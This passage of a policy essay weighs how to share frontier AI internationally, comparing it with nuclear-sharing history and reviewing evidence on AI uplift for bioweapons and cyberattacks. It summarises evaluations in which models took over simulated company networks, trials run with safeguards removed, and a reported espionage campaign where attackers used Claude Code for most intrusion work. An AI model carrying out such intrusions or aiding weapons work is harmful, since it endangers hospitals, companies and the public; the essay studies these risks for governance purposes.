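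The broadest new body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that another eight soon joined. WAICO's priorities include training people, doing joint research, matching countries' needs with suppliers and building open-source AI together.

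Any state can join WAICO, so it does not use exclusion as a safeguard. Its 37 members include Russia, Iran, Belarus, Myanmar and Sudan, some of which would probably fail a test of peaceful intentions. If the organisation relies on open-weight models, it has little reason to police its membership, because outsiders can download the same files. It would also be unable to withhold a model that turns out to be dangerous. SESEC observes that most members have limited technological capabilities and asks how WAICO will balance capacity building with governance standards. SESEC is also unsure whether the organisation will allow real variety or just spread Chinese-led standards.

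*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, recommends a middle course between open sharing and exclusion, with "controlled" flows of compute, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries, and AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Any such scheme would have to settle who controls the flows, which is also the hardest question about the Collaborative.

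Plans for building frontier models have involved much smaller groups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies. It rejects the comparison with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because such projects can include adversaries only if the work has no significant dual-use implications. It prefers to compare the partnership to a military programme led by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, with American allies sharing the costs. Keeping powerful AI within an alliance would avoid much of the proliferation problem, but it would mean giving up the broad coalition.

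Other proposals came from countries that feared dependence on the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could produce frontier models together. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, and warns that states without frontier models or the hardware to train them will have to choose between dependency and weakness. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, from February 2026, similarly argues that middle powers, including India, Japan and Britain, should pool the costs, because a superpower might use their dependence to coerce them.

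That warning looked less theoretical in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model, for reasons of domestic cybersecurity. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, called the loss to America's allies "mere collateral damage". That month, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. This comes close to the protective use that Ho and colleagues imagined, but the access would go to allies of the country that owns the technology.

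At a Paris summit in December 2026, seven European countries, including France, Germany and Poland, launched a joint laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, complained there that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the previous year, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). The laboratory has more than €1 billion in initial funding and is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

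Like the Collaborative, the laboratory will be a non-profit with public and private backers. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the seven countries are considering contributing 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Other European states will be able to join the consortium that owns it. The founders say they want open science and hope to create companies from the results, but they have not yet decided on what terms the laboratory will publish its models or their weights. If it builds a frontier model, those terms will determine whether a hospital in a poorer country or the extortion gang can get a copy.

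## What does nuclear history show about sharing a dual-use technology?

Governments faced a similar choice over atomic energy. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. American officials knew that the plants that might one day generate electricity would have much in common with those that made bombs, and they tried to draw a line between the two. Governments have redrawn that line several times since, and Ho and colleagues borrowed from two of the resulting schemes in designing the Collaborative.

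### Dividing the safe from the dangerous

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to plan the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power agency, led its consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs. Their plan, published that March, became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

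The consultants doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes, but they also thought a complete international monopoly would be hard to live under and might lose public support. So they proposed that an Atomic Development Authority run only the dangerous work and leave the rest to nations, companies and universities.

They called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could with small changes solve, any one of the three problems in making a bomb: obtaining uranium, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion), and building a weapon from the result. Mining was therefore dangerous, and so were enrichment, which concentrates the uranium-235, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. They called an activity safe if, with very little supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to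 a weapon, whatever its operators intended. The clearest example was the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and research. Small research reactors also counted as safe if they ran at low power.

The consultants proposed to allow power stations by "denaturing" their fuel, which means mixing it with other forms of the same element so that it works in a reactor but not, by any method they knew, in a bomb. A government that diverted denatured fuel would have to shut down the reactor, remove radioactive waste from the fuel, separate out the denaturant in a complex plant and set up a weapons factory. The consultants thought this might take two or three years, which would give other governments time to respond. Some of the public misunderstood how much safety denaturing offered, and in April the State Department (1946) released a clarification.

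The consultants themselves pointed out weaknesses in the line between safe and dangerous activities. Dangerous plants would have to make the fuel for the safe reactors, and the consultants calculated that each kilowatt of safe power would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous plant. The Authority would therefore own about half of any large atomic power industry. The consultants also warned that the line "will not stay fixed" as techniques improved. The Authority would need to do its own research to keep redrawing the line, and would not deserve confidence if it could not.

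Denaturing has been a less lasting safeguard for plutonium than for uranium. The political scientist Nicholas Miller notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that even the most common type of power reactor can produce plutonium that works in weapons. The uranium fuel in most nuclear power stations today has too low a concentration of uranium-235 for a bomb.

### Why the plan failed

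President Truman adopted the plan and chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch proposed an authority much like the one the consultants had designed, but he added swift punishment for any country that broke the rules. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

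The Soviet government wanted the opposite order, with atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before any system of control was set up. It also refused to give up its veto, which was its main protection in an organisation where the United States had far more support. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

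Baruch's additions made agreement harder, though the original plan might have failed too. Stalin had ordered an intensive bomb programme in August 1945. According to Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, US Secretary of State James Byrnes thought it foolish to give up such a military advantage and did not trust the Soviet Union. The failure is weak evidence about whether the technical separation would have worked, since nobody tried it. The leader and its main rival couldn't agree on who should give something up first, and the single world developer that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for AI would raise the same problem.

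### Atoms for Peace and the bargain

For the next few years the United States relied on secrecy. Congress barred the government from sharing atomic information even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952.

President Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953 that the nuclear powers give some of their material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Over the following years, the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries supplied research reactors, fuel and training directly to other governments. This was close to the arrangement that the 1946 consultants had rejected, in which countries run their own facilities and inspectors check on them. The early controls were also loose. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation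 Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, calls the export of large quantities of weapons-grade uranium as research reactor fuel the most obvious excess of the period.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and also applies safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks to verify that nobody diverts material to weapons. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds it unclear which task should come first when they conflict. Some evidence suggests that promotion often came first. Former senior safeguards officials told Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, that before 2005 their department reviewed aid projects only after the event. One retired official recalled that when he marked several projects as a proliferation risk, his colleagues were stunned and had no plan for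 how to respond. The countries on the IAEA's board often knew little about the projects they approved. Of 1,565 projects that the US government flagged for possible risk between 1998 and 2006, only 3% came with more than a title.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made access to peaceful nuclear technology part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return they could expect help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes this exchange as a system of rewards and benefits. Article IV of the treaty, quoted in Volpe (2017), recognises the "inalienable right" of every party to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination".

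The right also covers enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, so a government can build most of what it needs for a bomb while staying within the Treaty. Miller cites Iran as the most recent country to use the Treaty as cover in this way.

Access is also harder to withdraw once countries see it as a right. The IAEA's board cancelled or suspended some technical projects in Iran because of concern about its nuclear programme. Developing countries including Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela complained of political manipulation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Western diplomats answered that the board could not support projects that might lead to proliferation.

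### India's test

India had not signed the Treaty. In 1956 Canada had agreed to supply it with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water for the reactor. India promised to use CIRUS for peaceful purposes only but did not have to admit inspectors. The reactor started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, much of which India came to supply itself, and could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. Indian engineers built a separate plant to extract the plutonium from the used fuel.

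On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS. The government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and insisted that it had kept its promise. The claim was more plausible than it sounds, because the United States had spent years studying the use of nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. Canada, which had told India in 1971 that it did not accept this interpretation of the promise, cut off nuclear assistance.

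The 1946 consultants would have classed CIRUS as dangerous, because they considered a research reactor safe only if it made too little plutonium to matter, whatever its stated purpose. Canada and the United States instead relied on CIRUS's stated purpose.

CIRUS saved India time and money, but India would probably have reached a bomb by some other route, because it had able physicists, its own uranium and a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour in China. Hymans quotes the arms control analyst Joseph Cirincione, who said of the Indian bomb, "We basically gave it to them." Hymans also reports a more careful judgment from Henry Sokolski, a critic of Atoms for Peace, who thinks nuclear weapons would have spread without the programme, but later and to fewer countries.

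After the test, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to hold back enrichment and reprocessing technology. The IAEA stopped helping countries with these technologies in 1977. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on inspections at all of the recipient's facilities, including those built without American help, and the Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. The exporters had returned to something like the division of 1946, except that the countries that already had the dangerous plants kept them, and no international authority ran them on everyone's behalf.

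### What the statistics show

India is only one case, and a country's wish for a bomb may explain both its interest in reactors and its later weapons programme. Political scientists have tried to answer the question by comparing many countries over many years.

For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann assembled more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries that had received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to obtain a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The result held even for help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist. If he is right, the line between safe and dangerous activities offers much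 less protection than the 1946 consultants hoped.

Brown and Kaplow studied aid from the IAEA, which reaches countries that other governments may not want to help. They compared the agency's national projects from 1972 onwards with countries' weapons programmes up to 2000. They expected aid to matter most when it concerned the nuclear fuel cycle, such as finding and processing uranium or designing and running reactors. This help could supply infrastructure, hands-on experience and contacts with suppliers. A former IAEA inspector told them that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources developed with the agency's help.

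Their statistical model estimated the chance that a country had an active weapons programme in a given year, allowing for its industrial strength, military disputes, nuclear-armed rivals, alliances, trade and membership of the Treaty. For an otherwise average country, an increase in fuel-cycle projects from 0.7 (the mean) to 4.1 raised that chance more than fivefold, from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country resembling Iran in 2000, a similar increase added 12 percentage points to the chance.

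These projects were a small part of the IAEA's aid, receiving less than 6% of project spending in 2010, or about $6.6 million. Most of the rest went to fields such as medicine, farming and safety. Countries without weapons programmes took part in slightly more medical and industrial projects than countries with them. Brown and Kaplow's results therefore offer more hope than Fuhrmann's of separating benefit from hazard, because an agency could drop the riskiest projects and keep most of its work.

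One objection is that governments that already want a bomb ask for this kind of help. Brown and Kaplow tested the timing and found that fuel-cycle projects predicted the start of a weapons programme even three years later, though with less statistical confidence. That supports the view that the help comes first, but a government may privately want a bomb for much longer than three years before it does anything researchers can date. For countries that already had weapons programmes, the three-year link disappeared, and Brown and Kaplow suspect that those governments were seeking out useful aid.

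### The disagreement over Fuhrmann's result

Four critics responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, *International Security*, the following summer, and he replied in the same exchange (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, attributes proliferation in his own research to "sensitive" assistance, such as help with bomb designs or with building enrichment and reprocessing plants, and not to ordinary cooperation. On his account, suppliers can keep training scientists and building power stations as long as they withhold a short list of technologies, while Fuhrmann's account implies that every kind of help carries some risk.

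In a later book, Fuhrmann separated the agreements by type, and Miller reports that those on nuclear energy were still associated with a higher likelihood of seeking weapons. Miller objects that signing an agreement doesn't mean building a reactor, since more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began construction. Brown and Kaplow also found that the agreements no longer predicted weapons programmes once they accounted for IAEA projects, although they studied a shorter period and did not claim to have tested Fuhrmann's full theory.

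Miller counted actual power reactors from 1954 to 2000. A "country-year" in his table is one country observed for one year. The last column is his percentages multiplied by his totals, which shows how few cases the percentages are based on.

| Situation in a given year | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Approximate number of starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
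| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |

Countries with working reactors were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme than those without. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the chance more than doubled, but the difference shrank once he controlled for wealth and industry. The odds were then about 40% higher for countries with energy programmes, but this difference was not statistically significant. Having a basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Countries with energy programmes were also not much more likely to succeed in getting a bomb. Of the countries that have sought one since 1954, four of the nine with energy programmes got one, compared with three of the eight without.

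Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks two political effects work against this. An energy programme gives foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors something to watch, so a secret weapons programme alongside it is easier to detect. And a country that relies on imported fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions. Israel and North Korea built plutonium reactors in secret without the cover of a power programme. In the 1980s American analysts underestimated Iraq's weapons effort partly because they assumed it would need a large foreign reactor.

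Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Miller left out research reactors, so his results cannot rule out a proliferation risk from the type of reactor that India used. He also acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power because new weapons programmes are so rare. The data include only about fifteen, so a different judgment about one country can change the result. When Miller removed Iran, whose power project was dormant when its weapons work began, the only link that had been close to statistical significance no longer was.

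Hymans challenges a different assumption, that recipients acquire whatever technology suppliers share. They often fail to master it because the know-how comes from hands-on experience that suppliers cannot or will not pass on. Aid may even weaken a weapons programme by giving scientists careers elsewhere. Yugoslavia under Tito received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European countries at a time of minimal controls. Its scientists, who now had contacts abroad, became more willing to argue with the regime or to leave, and the nuclear programme collapsed. Hymans does not claim that this happened everywhere, and he accepts that Atoms for Peace helped some countries towards a bomb. The same brain drain would also worry a development agency, because the country would lose doctors and engineers.

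### Supplying fuel without the factory

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, one of the Collaborative's precedents, is a more recent attempt to supply a benefit without the means of making it. A country that runs reactors but doesn't trust foreign suppliers has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, which can also make material for bombs. The fuel bank weakens that reason. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to load one large power reactor. If politics interrupts a country's normal supply, the country can buy from the bank at the market price, provided it is meeting its safeguards obligations. Governments and the American investor Warren Buffett gave the bank $150 million, and its uranium arrived in late 2019.

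The physical separation is good but incomplete. Low-enriched uranium cannot explode, but the early stages of enrichment take most of the effort of reaching weapons grade, so the fuel would give any country with a secret enrichment plant a head start. A reactor burning the fuel also makes plutonium, which is useless for weapons until someone extracts it.

The political separation is harder. Countries can use the bank without renouncing enrichment, because many governments would have seen such a condition as giving up their Article IV rights. The United States has obtained promises to forgo enrichment in separate deals with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan. According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, an American official disliked the label "Gold Standard" for these deals because it made her government's other agreements look worse.

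It is also unclear how much the bank changes any government's decision about enrichment. Brown and Kaplow wrote in 2014 that a fuel blockade had never interrupted a country's nuclear power. A guarantee of fuel will not satisfy a government that wants enrichment for prestige or to keep open the option of building a bomb.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Hosted access to an AI model resembles the fuel bank, because the customer gets the output and the supplier keeps the machinery. Miller's political restraints could also apply, since the supplier can see how customers use the model, and customers who depend on it risk losing access if they break the rules. A supplier that hands over model weights is in a position more like Canada's with CIRUS after 1960, when Canada could threaten to withhold future help but could not take back the reactor.

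But reactor fuel has one use, while a general AI model's answers can help a hospital or an extortion gang. Those answers may therefore be dangerous even if the customer never gets the means of producing them. A strong general model would fail the 1946 test of safety, which requires an activity to be harmless whatever its operators intend.

Copying also makes a theft harder to notice. Nuclear inspectors compare how much material a plant has with how much it should have, and investigate if some is missing. Someone who steals a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. A stolen model is cheaper to modify than nuclear fuel, because removing the denaturant from fuel takes an industrial plant, whereas fine-tuning a model takes some rented chips and a set of examples.

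The nuclear controls depended on a scarce material. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 considered the problem manageable because no one could make a bomb without uranium. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, it said, preventing misuse would be "vastly more difficult". Running an AI model uses electricity but does not use up the weights. The nearest equivalent to uranium is advanced chips, which is why some writers have proposed chip agreements modelled on the Treaty. However, chips have many ordinary uses, and the same chip can train one model after another.

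Frontier AI also differs from nuclear technology in who controls it. In 1946 the American government owned the bomb plants and could offer to hand them to an international authority. Private companies build most frontier AI models and already sell access around the world, so a government that wanted to copy Atoms for Peace would first have to buy the technology or compel its owners to share it. The recipients of nuclear aid were governments too, so the statistics cover only decisions by governments, which have reactors to inspect and trade to lose. They don't show how criminals would behave if they obtained a dangerous technology.

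Finally, AI changes much faster than nuclear technology. Fourteen years passed between the start-up of CIRUS and the Indian test, and the IAEA took another three to stop supplying the most sensitive technologies. Anderljung and colleagues found that AI developers commonly matched one another's results within one to two years, and some models now overtake their predecessors within months. If an international agency took three years to redraw the line between safe and dangerous models, its new rules would cover models that hardly anyone still used. Delaying access also reduces risk more with AI, because a model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as software makers fix them, whereas a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city.

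## How much danger does access to a frontier model pass on?

Political scientists could study nuclear sharing using half a century of records on reactors and weapons programmes. Frontier AI has no such record, so researchers test its dangers directly. They give people, or the model itself, a task that an attacker would need to complete, and measure how much of it gets done. The results differ between biology and computer security, and depend on who gets access.

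### The right comparison

Uplift compares people with a model to people without it, so a model adds little danger by answering a question that a library could answer. Anthropic applied this test when it launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, warning that malicious people seeking to do serious harm might get help from the models that they "couldn't have received from other sources".

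In a typical experiment, some participants get the model and the internet, and others get only the internet. Uplift is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. An uplift of 2 means the model doubled participants' chances of success, and an uplift of 1 means it made no difference.

Even a large uplift can leave the danger small. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a fivefold uplift raises it to one in 200,000. An attacker also needs materials, money, persistence and the wish to do harm, and a model supplies none of these. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a fivefold uplift for novices in the laboratory to go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused disease outbreak. The forecast may have risen less than fivefold because novices are only one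 possible source of an outbreak.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Much of the concern about AI and biology comes from exam results. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. But a good score doesn't show that a beginner could use the model to do the lab work.

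Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the largest public trial of its kind. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

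The study randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 people to use only the internet. The models ran without the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference.

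The AI group did better on some other measures. Of its members, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 stages, and more of the AI group than the internet group reached all but one of them.

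Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success, but they put the probability that it helped at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which is a reason for caution, but other versions of their statistical model gave similar pooled estimates.

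The trial was too small to settle whether AI helps novices complete the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The set-up was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or build a laboratory, and some tasks were easier than the real ones. But they had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could spend months learning to get better answers.

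The trial tested ordinary laboratory skills, so it measured a benefit as well as a danger. Its results give little support to a university that hopes AI can stand in for laboratory teachers. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI users found AI less helpful at the end than in the second week. If inexperience at the bench keeps a novice from making something dangerous, it also limits what a biology student in a poorly staffed university can gain from access.

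### Would newer models help more?

Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, and models have improved since 2025. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on the DNA assembly task, which begins with choices a person can make entirely on a computer.

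Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, so the low success rate seemed to come from poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several options, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

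Part of the failure therefore came from bad advice, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The 41% may overstate how well everyone else would have done, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it suggests that a trial with newer models could find a larger uplift.

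Mid-2025 models already helped a great deal with problems that people solve entirely on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered.

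The comparison with experts favoured the novices, who had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also small, with only ten people doing the written and multiple-choice tasks. But the gap between novices with and without AI was large. The models also often did better alone than with a novice using them, so more skilful users might have gained more.

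Anthropic's tests show a similar gap between planning and doing. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, a small 2024 test of basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Anthropic's Claude model helped. In a later test, people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People using Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer important mistakes than people with only the internet. Anthropic then added protections to the model because it could no longer rule out that Claude would help people who have basic scientific training.

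The newest trial uses a different baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, includes a small planning study that compares Beam with Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The study involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Comparing two open models is a sensible way to test what one more release adds, but it can't show how much either model adds to what people can already find on the internet. Each release in a long series could also look harmless compared with the one before.

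Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so experts disagree about how much inexperience still protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue from their own team's laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. According to a Greek summary on enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk and that he worries more about future models built specifically for biological research. A laboratory trial would be the best way to test these expert judgments.

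### Attacks on simulated networks

An attack on a computer network requires no manual skill, and an AI model can carry out much of the work itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to measure this ability. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

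In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover by any model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level computer security tasks.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the April version had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. Two companies had models that could sometimes do the whole sequence, and one had markedly improved its model without launching a new one.

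The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no staff watching for intruders and little of the defensive software that companies often install, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems in these conditions, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

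That limit is little comfort to the understaffed hospital from the earlier example, because its network may be closer to the simulation than a bank's would be. AISI's test may also understate what a well-funded attacker could do, because the model was still improving when it reached AISI's cap on computing.

AISI measured what the models can do but not their uplift, because it did not compare people attempting the same attack with and without AI. An expert who could take over the network in 20 hours would mainly save time by using Mythos Preview. A novice who could not do it without AI might gain the entire capability, but would first have to get into a network and learn to direct the model. AISI did not test whether novices can do either.

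Any such measurement goes out of date quickly because models are improving so fast. On a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Both models succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely.

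On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly warned that they expected frontier AI to transform both attack and defence, on a timeline that "is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They said AI was lowering barriers for attackers and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

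The agencies published no data with their warning to business leaders, and because they are responsible for defence, they have reason to err on the side of alarm. They may also know of attacks that they cannot discuss. They advised installing security updates faster and dealing with unsupported systems, which are the jobs that an overstretched hospital finds hardest. They also advised defenders to use AI, which would be harder for an organisation without access to strong models.

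### A campaign against real targets

Attackers have used a commercial model in a real cyber espionage campaign. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025 and described the case two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

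SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the model did 80–90% of the work in the intrusions. The attackers broke into a few of the organisations, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

The case shows that access to a hosted model can pass on a harmful capability even when the owner keeps the weights and runs safeguards. Hosting also let Anthropic detect and disrupt the campaign.

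The campaign is weaker evidence of uplift. State hackers broke into companies long before AI could help them, and the 80–90% figure measures how much labour the model replaced, not how many of the break-ins would have failed without Claude. The group may have gained mainly in scale, attacking 30 organisations with the staff it once needed for a few. The account also comes from Anthropic, which had the records but had a commercial interest in how people saw its models and safeguards.

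### A novice, a skilled group and a state

In biology, access probably matters most to a skilled group that lacks some specialist knowledge. They can already do the bench work that most of Hong's participants could not do, so they need a model only for the knowledge they lack. They can also recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

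The evidence for this is still thin. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested trained biologists with and without AI. The most direct statement is in Anthropic's June 2026 safety assessment of Mythos 5, where the company judged that, for chemical and biological weapons, the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known types of weapon but not with new ones, and admitted that the second judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. A company has little to gain from exaggerating the danger of its product to regulators, though it may gain a reputation for building powerful models or for candour.

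A novice gains a lot of biological knowledge from a model, but the laboratory results don't firmly show that this is enough, and other barriers remain. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a summary of a policy analysis. Withholding a model restricts only the information.

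A state can hire biologists and build laboratories, so denying it a model would slow a weapons programme without preventing one. According to the analysis that ScholarPeer summarises, governments mostly have to deter such programmes. States may still find the models useful. In 2026 Anthropic blocked several attempts to use Claude for pathogen research that might have contributed to weapons, and some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. But the requests don't show that the answers would have told the people asking anything new.

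Computer attacks look different because the model can do the work as well as explain it. Access probably matters most to people with limited skills, such as a small extortion gang. The gang may know how to get into a hospital's network and collect a ransom but have nobody who can carry out the steps in between, which AISI simulated. A complete novice could gain even more in principle, but would have to do the rest of the attack without experience. A state with its own hackers gains speed and scale, as the espionage campaign suggests, and can probably develop or steal a capable model if nobody will sell it one.

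These differences affect how much the Frontier AI Collaborative could have achieved by excluding states with aggressive aims. Exclusion would deny relatively little capability to a government with strong laboratories and hackers. A government without them is closer to the skilled group, and access could give it abilities that would otherwise take years to build.

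## Can controlled access allow good uses and block bad ones?

A company that hosts a model sees every request before the model answers, so it can try to help an understaffed hospital and refuse an extortion gang. But it still has to tell them apart, and in 2026 the leading AI companies increasingly did this by vetting customers.

### Lending the tool without the file

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gave an early account of controlled access, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the main example. He points out that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer that hosts the model can let people use it without giving them a copy.

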